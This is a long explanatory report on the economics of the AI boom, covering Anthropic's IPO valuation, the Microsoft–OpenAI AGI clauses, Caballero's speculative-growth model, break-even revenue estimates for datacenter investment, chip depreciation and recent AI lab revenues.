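American employers paid about $15 trillion in wages and benefits in 2024, and $745 billion is about 5% of that. Customers would want more than a dollar's worth of work for each dollar they spend on AI. If they got three dollars' worth, Anthropic's systems would be doing about $2.2 trillion of work a year worldwide. That would be a major change in the economy, but it falls far short of AI that can do *most* economically valuable mental work.

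The total grows when other developers are included. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors last valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which implies revenue of $423 billion in ten years on the same assumptions. Adding Anthropic at its listing price brings the total to almost $1.2 trillion, without counting Google's models or any others. Both companies could succeed without AGI, but each would need a large market that the other had not taken.

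A valuation is also an average over many possible futures. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that Anthropic builds AGI and is worth $30 trillion in 2036. That chance contributes $3 trillion of the $4.7 trillion they need. In the other 90% of cases, the company has to be worth only about $1.8 trillion, which would require revenue of $295 billion and growth of 16% a year.

So an investor who gives AGI no chance but expects a very successful software business could pay $83 a share, and so could one who expects a much smaller business and gives AGI a one-in-ten chance. The price doesn't show which of them bought the shares. But it is too high for an investor who thinks AI products will stop improving and sell only a little more than they do today.

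### The share price since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed their first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price, before recovering to $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 3 they closed at $121.04 (International Business Times, *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO*, 2026), 45.8% above the offer price.

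ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value that day at nearly $2.2 trillion. The shares rose another 4.1% on December 4, to about $126, implying a value of about $2.26 trillion. Under the original assumptions, the company would now need $1.1 trillion in revenue, which would take 32% growth a year for ten years. At the November low, the required revenue was about $660 billion. Little happened in those two weeks that could change Anthropic's prospects for 2036 that much, so short-term price changes are poor evidence of what investors have learned about future AI.

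The trading on December 4 is more informative because AI companies' prices moved in different directions. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reports that CoreWeave then fell 12.2%, Oracle fell 9.5%, and Nvidia, which had also delayed a quarterly filing, fell 7.8%. Anthropic rose. If its price depended mainly on whether AGI arrives at all, bad news about another leading developer would probably have lowered it too, so investors seem to have been judging which developer customers would pay.

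Other listings are weaker evidence of what investors expect from AI. Investors valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, but that includes its rocket and satellite internet businesses as well as xAI. Expectations for Anthropic's valuation changed a lot before it listed. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May and by summer expected it to list at $2 trillion, but technology shares fell in the autumn and it listed at $1.5 trillion.

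### Where advanced AI appears in documents for investors

Any assumptions about AGI in share prices are implicit, but companies describe future AI more openly when they raise money. Anthropic's prospectus does so in terms that commit the company to very little. Garfinkle reports that the prospectus calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and predicts an "age of miracles", while also warning of "existential risks to society".

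Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as centered on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Such AI would not necessarily be AGI, since it could be excellent at research and poor at most other jobs. But anyone who buys Anthropic's shares is investing in a company that thinks it needs much more capable AI to stay competitive.

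In August 2026, the press reported that Anthropic would tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly sales it could make if it served every possible customer, was $30 trillion. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Fortune (2026) that the market for AI that does a person's work from start to finish is in effect the labor market for that work. He added that specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems could take much of that market.

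Estimates like this have a poor record as forecasts. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting every journey by car and public transport, and SpaceX recently put its market at $28.5 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* objected that each company had defined its market so broadly that the number no longer constrained anything. Anthropic would need only 2.5% of $30 trillion to reach $745 billion, but that share is small only because the total includes a vast amount of work that no AI system does today.

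In its early documents, OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the first backers, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, so its valuation can now include AGI profits above the old caps.

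### The AGI clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI once gave AGI a direct legal effect, which the two companies have since reduced in stages:

- Under the partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft's license covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it.
- A 2023 agreement added the $100 billion profit test. According to The Information, that sum was the maximum total profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors.
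- In October 2025, when the decision passed to the expert panel, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.
- In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 whatever progress its technology made, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others.

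The original clause made AGI a risk for Microsoft, which would lose access to the technology it had paid for sooner if OpenAI declared AGI sooner. A Microsoft shareholder who expected AGI within a few years should have valued the partnership less for that reason. The clause shows that both companies took AGI seriously enough to write contract terms about it, but not that Microsoft was counting on AGI to repay its investment. Since April 2026, the payments have depended on OpenAI's sales and the date.

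The $100 billion test referred to total profit, not profit per year. Anthropic's listing price implies a profit of $186 billion in a single year, so by that test investors are counting on AGI, though not necessarily on AI that can do most people's jobs.

### How high valuations could justify themselves

So far the required return has been a fixed number that investors bring to the calculation. Caballero's *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), a paper by an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explores what happens if AI itself changes it. He describes a loop:

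1. Investors become optimistic, and the market value of capital rises above the cost of building more of it. Economists call the ratio of the two Tobin's q.
2. Building new capital is now profitable, so companies invest heavily.
3. AI begins to do work that people were paid for, and income shifts from wages to the owners of capital.
4. The owners save a larger part of their income as they get richer. More savings compete for investments, so the required return falls.
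5. A lower required return makes future profits worth more today, which supports the high valuations that started the process.

His long-run required return is R = ρ / (1 + θW), where W is the wealth of capital owners, ρ measures their impatience to spend, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. The required return therefore falls as capital owners get richer. In the earlier table, lowering it from 12% to 8% reduces the revenue needed to justify Anthropic's listing price from $745 billion to $518 billion.

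The loop also depends on the return on AI capital not falling as companies build more of it. Normally each extra machine earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. In Caballero's model, AI capital acts as additional workers, so returns stay level until AI reaches a limit set by data, compute or organizations' ability to use it.

### Two possible outcomes

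Under these assumptions, the same economy can have two stable outcomes. One has little capital, no AI doing workers' tasks and a high required return. The other has much more capital, AI deployed up to its limit and a low required return. The table shows why with simplified, invented numbers. Companies build AI capital if its return covers the required return plus depreciation, and that combined cost falls as capital owners get richer.

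| Case | Return on AI capital | Cost to cover when deployment starts | Cost to cover when deployment is complete | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 12% | 8% | Both |
| More productive AI | 13% | 12% | 8% | High-capital only |
| Disappointing AI | 7% | 12% | 8% | Low-capital only |
| Costlier funding or faster obsolescence | 10% | 15% | 11% | Low-capital only |

In the starting case, a company that builds alone loses money because it earns 10% and must cover a cost of 12%. If everyone builds, the cost falls to 8% and they all make money. Each investor's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, so shared beliefs can determine which outcome occurs. Optimism raises valuations, and the higher valuations fund the investment that later justifies the optimism.

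Pessimism can be self-fulfilling too. If investors lose confidence halfway through, valuations fall, companies stop investing and the capital stock shrinks back toward the low outcome, even though the technology has not changed.

The transition also requires the cost of building new capital to be in a middle range. If companies could add capital instantly and cheaply, its price would never rise far above its cost, but if building were too slow and expensive, high prices would not produce enough new capital.

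Caballero identifies four changes that could eliminate the high-capital outcome. AI could turn out less productive at human tasks than investors hoped. Government deficits could absorb the savings that would have funded AI. Lenders could charge AI companies more as their borrowing grows. New chips could make existing ones obsolete sooner, leaving each less time to earn back its price. In any of these cases, optimism could not sustain the boom because investment on that scale would no longer be profitable.

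Several of these pressures are already visible. Government bonds yield about 5%, Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% on deferred rent, and AI hardware loses value quickly. This doesn't show that the high-capital outcome is no longer possible, because nobody has measured how strong the pressures must be to rule it out.

Today's high interest rates are also consistent with the model, because Caballero expects rates to stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only once wealth has built up. But Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is trying to lower inflation. Rates at this stage therefore can't distinguish Caballero's account from an ordinary boom that will end badly.

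### Objections to the model's assumptions

The loop depends on AI replacing workers. In Caballero's equations, if workers start with two-thirds of national income and AI adds labor equal to half the workforce, their share falls to 44%. If AI mainly makes employees more productive, their share might not change, and the extra saving would not appear. The high-capital outcome requires AI to take over a large amount of human work, much more than is needed to justify Anthropic's listing price. It does not strictly require AGI, because AI can reach its limit while people still do many jobs.

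The model also divides society into workers, who own nothing and spend all their wages, and capitalists, who own everything. Share ownership in the United States is very concentrated, so this is not a large exaggeration, but many workers save through pensions. If AI reduced their wages, they would save less, which would offset some of the new saving by the rich. Governments might also tax capital more heavily to support people who lost income.

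The model also leaves out risk. Every investor in it earns the same return and knows where the economy is heading. A real investor in Anthropic demands extra return because the company might fail, and abundant savings could lower government bond yields without reducing that extra return by much. The model can include higher borrowing costs, but only as an assumed input.

Finally, the model has only one kind of company, so it can show why AI capital as a whole might deserve a high price, but not whether Anthropic, Oracle or Nvidia does. AI could raise the income of capital owners generally while competition wiped out the shareholders of a particular developer.

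Caballero's paper shows that high valuations and heavy investment can support each other without anyone acting irrationally. He calls the paper "a possibility argument". He does not claim that current valuations fit a model of rational investors, or estimate how likely the high-capital outcome is.

### Is this a bubble?

Whether the valuations are a bubble depends partly on the definition. A bubble usually means a price that no reasonable forecast of profits could support, which buyers pay because they expect to resell for more. Anthropic's listing price does not clearly meet that description. Justifying it required Anthropic to grow somewhat faster than Amazon had over a similar period, and Anthropic's revenue had just risen 45% in three months.

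The December price is harder to defend. Growth of 32% a year for a decade would take Anthropic's revenue past $1 trillion. An investor who pays $126 a share must expect that growth, accept a return well below 12%, or give some weight to a far larger outcome such as AGI. Some professional investors thought even the listing price was too high. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes an interview with Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, who called that price "too rich for our tastes" and cited doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's protection from competitors.

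Caballero argues that valuations can be fragile without being a bubble. Future profits may justify them, but only if investors stay confident long enough for companies to finish building. The share price determines how much of itself a company must sell to fund that building. Anthropic, for example, raised about $118 billion in November by selling shares at $83. At $126, it could have raised the same amount by selling a third fewer shares. If its price halved instead, it would have to sell twice as many shares for each new dollar of compute, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

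The answer may differ from company to company. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years on December 4, the same day that Anthropic's rose. If investors overpaid for Oracle's expected income from OpenAI, the market has already corrected at least part of that mistake without a general crash.

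## How much must AI earn to repay the spending?

A datacenter has to earn back most of its cost within a few years, while a share price can depend on profits a decade away. A datacenter's break-even revenue is the amount that covers its running costs, depreciation and the return its investors require. Published estimates of what AI must earn range from $650 billion a year to $6 trillion. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how much companies will spend, and partly because they measure different things. Some count one year's sales and others many years', and some count the cloud provider's revenue and others the customer's bill.

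### The break-even formula

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI equipment, and its investors require 10% a year. The equipment has to earn back the $100 billion before it becomes worthless, plus 10% a year on whatever the company has not yet recovered. A mortgage works the same way, with equal payments that cover the interest and gradually pay off the loan:

Yearly cash needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

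Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the equipment stays useful. If the equipment lasts four years, it must bring in $31.5 billion a year. In the first year, $10 billion of that is the investors' return, and the other $21.5 billion reduces the amount outstanding to $78.5 billion. The second year's return is then only $7.8 billion, and the fourth payment reduces the amount outstanding to zero. If the equipment lasts six years, $23.0 billion a year is enough.

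These amounts must be left over after paying running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. Break-even revenue is therefore each amount divided by the margin, the share of revenue left after those costs.

| Useful life | Cash needed after running costs, $ billion a year | Revenue at a 60% margin | Revenue at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 31.5 | 52.6 | 78.9 |
| Six years | 23.0 | 38.3 | 57.4 |

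The calculation must use the margin before depreciation. Companies usually deduct depreciation before they report a gross margin, so dividing by the reported margin would count the cost of the chips twice.

Raising the required return from 5% to 12% adds 17% to the yearly cash needed for chips that last four years, but 52% for buildings that last fifteen. The required return depends partly on who supplies the money, because lenders accept lower returns than shareholders. Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion of AI investment through 2030, $4.1 trillion of it financed by debt. If lenders wanted 7% and shareholders 15%, the average required return on that mix would be about 9%.

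### Separating chips from buildings

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of capital expenditure into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure, or roughly 70% equipment and 30% buildings and power supply. If the buildings and power supply last fifteen years, $100 billion split this way requires $26.0 billion a year if the equipment lasts four years and $20.0 billion if it lasts six. At a 60% margin, that takes $33 billion to $43 billion of annual revenue.

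S&P Global (2026) estimates the cost of building and running an inference datacenter over 15 to 20 years. That period suits the building but not its first set of chips. Applying a fifteen-year life to the entire $100 billion gives a requirement of only $13.1 billion a year, but this omits the cost of replacing the equipment two or three times during those years.

The cost of capacity is also uncertain. S&P Global puts capital costs at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for one campus work out at $41 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion, according to The Information. If equipment lasts four years and the margin is 60%, a gigawatt would need about $11 billion of revenue a year at the lowest of these prices and $22 billion at the highest. Inflation explains some of the difference. Microsoft attributed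 about $25 billion of its 2026 budget, which then stood at $190 billion, to more expensive components, especially memory chips. Microsoft has to earn back that $25 billion even though it bought no extra capacity.

### What the formula implies for 2026 and 2031

The hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 is about $650 billion if we count only the rise in their spending since 2022. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI share of about 75%, which would be about $600 billion of the $805 billion in the October guidance. The equity research newsletter vinays (2026) also counts smaller datacenter companies and new entrants such as SpaceX, and estimates about $850 billion. If the figure is $650 billion, repaying the 2026 purchases alone would take $217 billion to $282 billion of revenue a year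 at a 60% margin, or $325 billion to $423 billion at 40%.

Each later year of purchases adds to the revenue required, until the older equipment wears out. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and forecasts of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion for every year from 2027 to 2030. If three-quarters of this spending goes to AI, the equipment and buildings still in use in 2031 would need to bring in about $1.5 trillion of revenue that year at a 60% margin, or about $2.2 trillion at 40%.

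Chip life barely changes these totals. At a 60% margin, the company would need revenue of $1.45 trillion if its equipment lasts six years and $1.56 trillion if it lasts four. Shorter-lived chips must earn more each year, but with four-year equipment, the company would have retired everything it bought in 2025 and 2026 by 2031. It would need slightly more revenue from far fewer working chips, so each remaining chip would have to earn much more.

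### David Cahn's $200 billion and $600 billion questions

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) updates a calculation that Cahn began in September 2023 at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It doubles Nvidia's sales twice to estimate how much revenue AI must earn. In the original reasoning, which the writer Antoine Buteau quotes, the first doubling was for energy, because each dollar spent on a GPU adds roughly a dollar of energy costs. The second was for the 50% margin that the company using the GPU needs. GPU spending of $50 billion therefore required $200 billion of revenue.

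Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* applied the same steps in June 2024 and reached $600 billion, which implies Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year. Cahn used the first doubling to cover the cost of buildings and backup generators as well as energy. His estimate rose to $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. He reaches the latest figure a second way, by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend on datacenters in 2026.

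Cahn's figures are the total that end customers must pay over the life of the equipment bought in a single year, but other writers often treat them as yearly targets. For example, Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, describes the $600 billion as annual revenue. Spread over four to six years, $1.5 trillion comes to $250 billion to $375 billion a year. The break-even formula gives $250 billion to $325 billion a year for the same $750 billion of spending at a 60% margin, so Cahn's shortcut works well even though it includes no explicit return for investors.

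His four estimates add up to about $3 trillion, his rough total for everything companies have built since ChatGPT appeared. He expects estimates based on Nvidia's sales to become too low, because they leave out Google's TPUs and other custom chips, and because memory now makes up more of a datacenter's cost.

### Bain's $2 trillion and $6 trillion

*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, uses a different method. It estimates that meeting demand in 2030 would take about $500 billion of datacenter investment a year. Bain judges that cloud providers can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in revenue a year to support that investment.

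Bain then looked for that money in customers' budgets. It assumed that companies would move all their on-premises computing to the cloud, and would spend on new datacenters the money they saved by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. This left a gap of $800 billion. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) described the $2 trillion as the combined revenue that AI companies would need, and the gap as their shortfall. But much of the $1.2 trillion Bain found was existing IT spending moved to the cloud, so the total was not a forecast of AI sales.

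A year later, Bain tripled its estimate of required revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). The ratio of spending to revenue is still 25%, but Bain now projects annual spending of $1.5 trillion, which explicitly includes upgrades to installed chips, memory and networking. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) reports that spending "may reach as much as" $1.5 trillion, so the $6 trillion is closer to an upper limit than a central forecast. Bain expects existing uses of AI to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that revenue.

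The ratio of capital expenditure to revenue shows whether a company's budget looks like a healthy cloud provider's, but not when its equipment has paid for itself. Bain projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of spending on new capacity by 2030. Even if spending reaches the higher figure and equipment lasts four years, the formula gives required revenue of $2.8 trillion a year at a 60% margin and $4.2 trillion at 40%. Required revenue would reach Bain's $6 trillion only at a 28% margin. That $6 trillion is what the industry would need to keep investing $1.5 trillion every year, and it could break even on much less if it stopped expanding.

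### JPMorgan's $650 billion

In November 2025, JPMorgan produced the lowest of the widely quoted estimates. A 10% return on AI investment could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user, a calculation that *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) repeats. The estimate covered about $5.1 trillion of worldwide spending through 2030. The bank wrote that the revenue would be needed "into perpetuity", in a passage that the technology site 3DTested reproduced.

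A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which would leave $140 billion of the $650 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. But if 70% of the $5.1 trillion went on equipment that lasts six years, replacing it would cost about $600 billion a year on average. The $650 billion makes sense as income after most costs, or as revenue from assets that never wear out, but not as the total sales AI companies need. JPMorgan has since raised its spending forecast to $5.5 trillion, which would lift the requirement to about $700 billion at the same ratio.

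### Other estimates from 2026

In *The 12x Bet on AI*, Tunguz (2026) looks only at the hyperscalers' own AI revenue. He divides $431 billion of AI spending by a five-year life, adds 5% annual interest on the full amount and assumes a 60% margin. The required revenue is $180 billion a year, or $276 billion if the chips last only three years. His 5% rate is low, but he also charges interest on money the company has already recovered, and these two simplifications nearly cancel out. With a 10% return and a five-year life, the formula gives $190 billion a year.

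A Columbia Business School model estimates that American AI capacity built between 2025 and 2032 would need to earn $3.55 trillion a year once it has matured. The model's central scenario has nearly $9 trillion of investment and 188 gigawatts in operation, after allowing for cancelled and smaller projects, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The revenue figure is much larger than Tunguz's mainly because the model covers about twenty times as much spending.

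anomalyinvestments (2026), in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, describes an estimate by the investment firm Marathon Asset Management. Marathon starts with $3 trillion of datacenter investment from 2025 to 2028, of which $1.8 trillion is hardware with a life of 5.5 years. Paying for the hardware takes just over $500 billion a year. If datacenter operators need 20% of their revenue as free cash flow, they must take in $2.5 trillion, and their business customers would have to collect close to $3 trillion to earn a similar margin. The 20% margin accounts for most of the size of this estimate. At 60%, the same $500 billion would require about $830 billion of revenue.

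Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that datacenter owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to earn 12% on their investment, but the research firm Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. Part of the $4.9 trillion gap arises because the count stops in 2030. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of spending from 2025 through 2030, and equipment bought near the end of that period, such as a server bought in mid-2030, would still have years of use left. Even with more time, Gartner expects owners to reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

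The table puts the estimates on a common basis. The last column divides the revenue needed each year by the total investment it has to repay.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Spending covered | Whose revenue | Target date | Yearly revenue per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $650 billion a year | $5.1 trillion, worldwide | AI industry | Indefinite, after spending through 2030 | $0.13 |
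| Columbia, 2026 | $3.55 trillion a year | Nearly $9 trillion, United States | All revenue from the capacity | When capacity built by 2032 matures | $0.39 |
| Cahn, 2024 | $600 billion over equipment life | One year, about $300 billion | End customers | None | $0.40 over five years |
| Cahn, 2026 | $1.5 trillion over equipment life | One year, about $750 billion | End customers | None | $0.40 over five years |
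| Tunguz, 2026 | $180 billion a year | $431 billion | Hyperscalers | Within five years | $0.42 |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion a year | $500 billion a year | Based on cloud providers | 2030 | $0.80 on five years' spending |
| Marathon | $2.5 trillion a year | $3 trillion | Datacenter operators | 2028 | $0.83 |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion a year | $5–6.5 trillion by 2030 | AI industry | 2031 | $0.92–1.20 |
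| Gartner, 2026 | $8.5 trillion in total | $7.5 trillion, worldwide | Datacenter owners | End of 2030 | Not comparable |

The formula gives required earnings of $0.33 to $0.43 per dollar of investment at a 60% margin and $0.50 to $0.65 at 40%. Cahn, Tunguz and the Columbia model therefore give very similar figures per dollar. Their headline numbers range from $180 billion to $3.55 trillion mainly because they include different amounts of spending. JPMorgan's estimate is low because it allows little for replacing chips, and Bain's are high because the firm assumes heavy investment will continue.

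People disagree mainly about how much companies will spend, what margin they can keep, and how long the equipment will generate revenue. Together, these differences could easily change the amount AI must earn by a factor of three.

### Counting the same money twice

Adding AI developers' revenue to cloud providers' AI revenue can count the same money twice. In July–September 2026, Anthropic's compute costs equaled about 58% of its revenue. If a developer pays that share to a cloud provider, $100 from a customer becomes $158 of combined "AI revenue".

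Because of this flow, two correct estimates of the revenue one datacenter needs can differ, depending on whose revenue they count. The owner of the mixed $100 billion investment needs $43 billion a year if the equipment lasts four years and the margin is 60%. If developers rent all of it and spend 58% of their revenue on compute, their customers have to pay them $75 billion a year. An analyst can compare the $43 billion with cloud revenue or the $75 billion with developers' sales, but comparing the $43 billion with developers' sales would make repayment look much closer than it is.

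Gartner expects sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and attributes no more than 30% of that revenue to infrastructure. Most of the rest goes to companies that sell applications and models. At 30%, its $3.6 trillion for datacenter owners would correspond to about $12 trillion of AI sales over the whole period, which suggests that the $4.4 trillion is for 2030 alone.

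Adding AI labs' spending to the hyperscalers' budgets can also count the same datacenters twice, which overstates how much AI must earn. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, put Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined capital expenditure at about $100 billion a year, but noted that Amazon and Microsoft were doing most of it for them. Much of Anthropic's $900 billion of compute commitments is future rent on datacenters that already appear in the hyperscalers' budgets.

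A looser definition of revenue can hide the problem altogether. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) found figures for the 2025 "AI market" ranging from $37 billion (American businesses' spending on generative AI) to $1.478 trillion (all AI spending worldwide). The larger total includes servers and other hardware, so comparing it with required revenue would count the industry's costs as income.

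Some returns on AI spending never appear as AI revenue. Meta uses its chips to choose advertisements and Google uses its own to improve search, so the benefit appears in advertising sales. Tunguz leaves these internal uses out of his calculation, which makes the hyperscalers' position look worse than it is.

### How long do AI chips keep earning?

A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the cost on its books. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run. If a company writes off $100 billion of equipment over six years but the equipment stops earning after four, the company overstates its profit by $8.3 billion a year for four years and then still has $33 billion to write off. A wrong accounting life misleads shareholders, but the investment itself may fail if the economic life is too short to recover the cost.

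Companies disagree about how long similar equipment will remain useful. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Dubach reports that Amazon expected this to reduce its 2025 operating income by $700 million, after a $920 million charge for retiring other equipment early. In the same month, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft have used estimates of up to six years.

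Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks these lives are far too long. He estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His argument depends on how quickly new chips make old ones uncompetitive. Cahn made a similar point in 2024 about Nvidia's B100, which promised 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25% higher price. That is twice the computation per dollar, so once new chips were plentiful, customers would pay only about half as much as before to rent an old one.

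Rental prices for AI chips have both fallen and risen. In June 2025 Amazon Web Services cut its on-demand price for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips by about 44%, less than two years after it first offered them. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving newer H200 servers by about 15%. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. This is good evidence that an older chip can keep its value during a shortage, but it covers only one batch and comes from a company whose accounts assume its chips last six years.

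Old chips do stay in use. Intrator said that CoreWeave's 2020-model A100s were fully booked, and a Google executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full capacity. By contrast, Huang, who was selling the replacement, joked that once Nvidia's next generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100). But full use does not settle the dispute, because an owner will keep a paid-for chip running as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, even if the rent is far too low to repay what the chip cost.

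The break-even example assumed equal earnings every year. If rents instead fall 20% a year, $100 billion of equipment must earn $41.7 billion after running costs in its first year to repay investors within four years. Extending the equipment's life to six years lowers that figure by 15%, to $35.2 billion. The reduction would be 27% if earnings stayed level, but with falling rents the chips earn much less in the last two years. How fast rents fall can therefore matter more than whether the chips still work in year six.

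Better software can slow the fall in what each chip earns. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft grouped requests by length so that a few very long ones would not hold up the many short ones. In an hour of peak traffic, this roughly halved the GPUs needed for the same work. An owner with enough customers could use the spare chips to earn more from the same investment. But competition would push owners to pass some of the saving on to customers, and the price of a token at a given level of model quality is already falling.

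A shortage of electricity could lead datacenter owners to replace chips sooner, even while demand is strong. When a datacenter can't get more power, each old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more work. The owner may then replace chips that still cover their running costs, because new ones would earn more from the same grid connection. Whether this is profitable depends on the price of the new chips, which the owner must also recover.

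## How much does AI earn now, and what do revenue analysts conclude?

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in July–September 2026, up from roughly $5 billion in the same months of 2025. That is an annual rate of $108 billion, far short of the hundreds of billions a year that the equipment bought in 2026 alone has to earn. Anthropic's sales now cover nearly all of its operating costs, while OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns. Optimists and sceptics mostly accept these figures but disagree about whether the growth will last and whether customers gain enough from AI to keep paying for it.

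### What the revenue figures measure

Auditors have examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts for 2025, but not their results for 2026. Anthropic published its quarterly results for 2026 in its prospectus, and Rijo notes that they are unaudited. OpenAI's 2026 results come from investor documents that reporters saw or heard about. Annualized revenue is the least reliable measure, because it extrapolates a whole year's revenue from a recent month or quarter.

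For companies growing this fast, annualized revenue can be far above actual revenue for the year. Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and ended the year at an annualized $9 billion. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 but had claimed $20 billion annualized, a gap that Gizmodo attributed to "funky business math". Both OpenAI figures can be right if its sales late in the year were running at an annual rate of $20 billion.

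The two developers also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, about $20 of every $100 according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules allow both methods.

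Because of this difference, the press reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October. The $70 billion figure is based on Anthropic's method. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10.0 billion by the ratio of these two figures gives about $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17.0 billion.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times its revenue a year earlier. The table uses figures from the prospectus as summarized by Tully and by *Anthropic*, a company profile from the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and operating result come from subtracting later quarters from the totals.

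| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure costs, $ billion | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss, $ billion | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew much faster than the cost of serving customers, which Kahn puts at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year. Serving customers made up about a quarter of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for those months, and most of the rest presumably paid for research and training new models. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of research computing, but this exceeds the whole compute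 bill, so it probably includes staff and other research costs.

If $2.4 billion is the full cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after that cost, which is its gross margin. Before Anthropic published its accounts, analysts at the data firm PitchBook (2026) used information about compute to estimate a gross margin of only 44% for the second quarter. Anthropic's accounting raises the 85% figure by recording the cloud providers' cut under sales and marketing instead of as a cost of serving customers. Sacra also warns that revenue per dollar of compute is not a margin on sales, because the compute is used for research as well as for serving customers.

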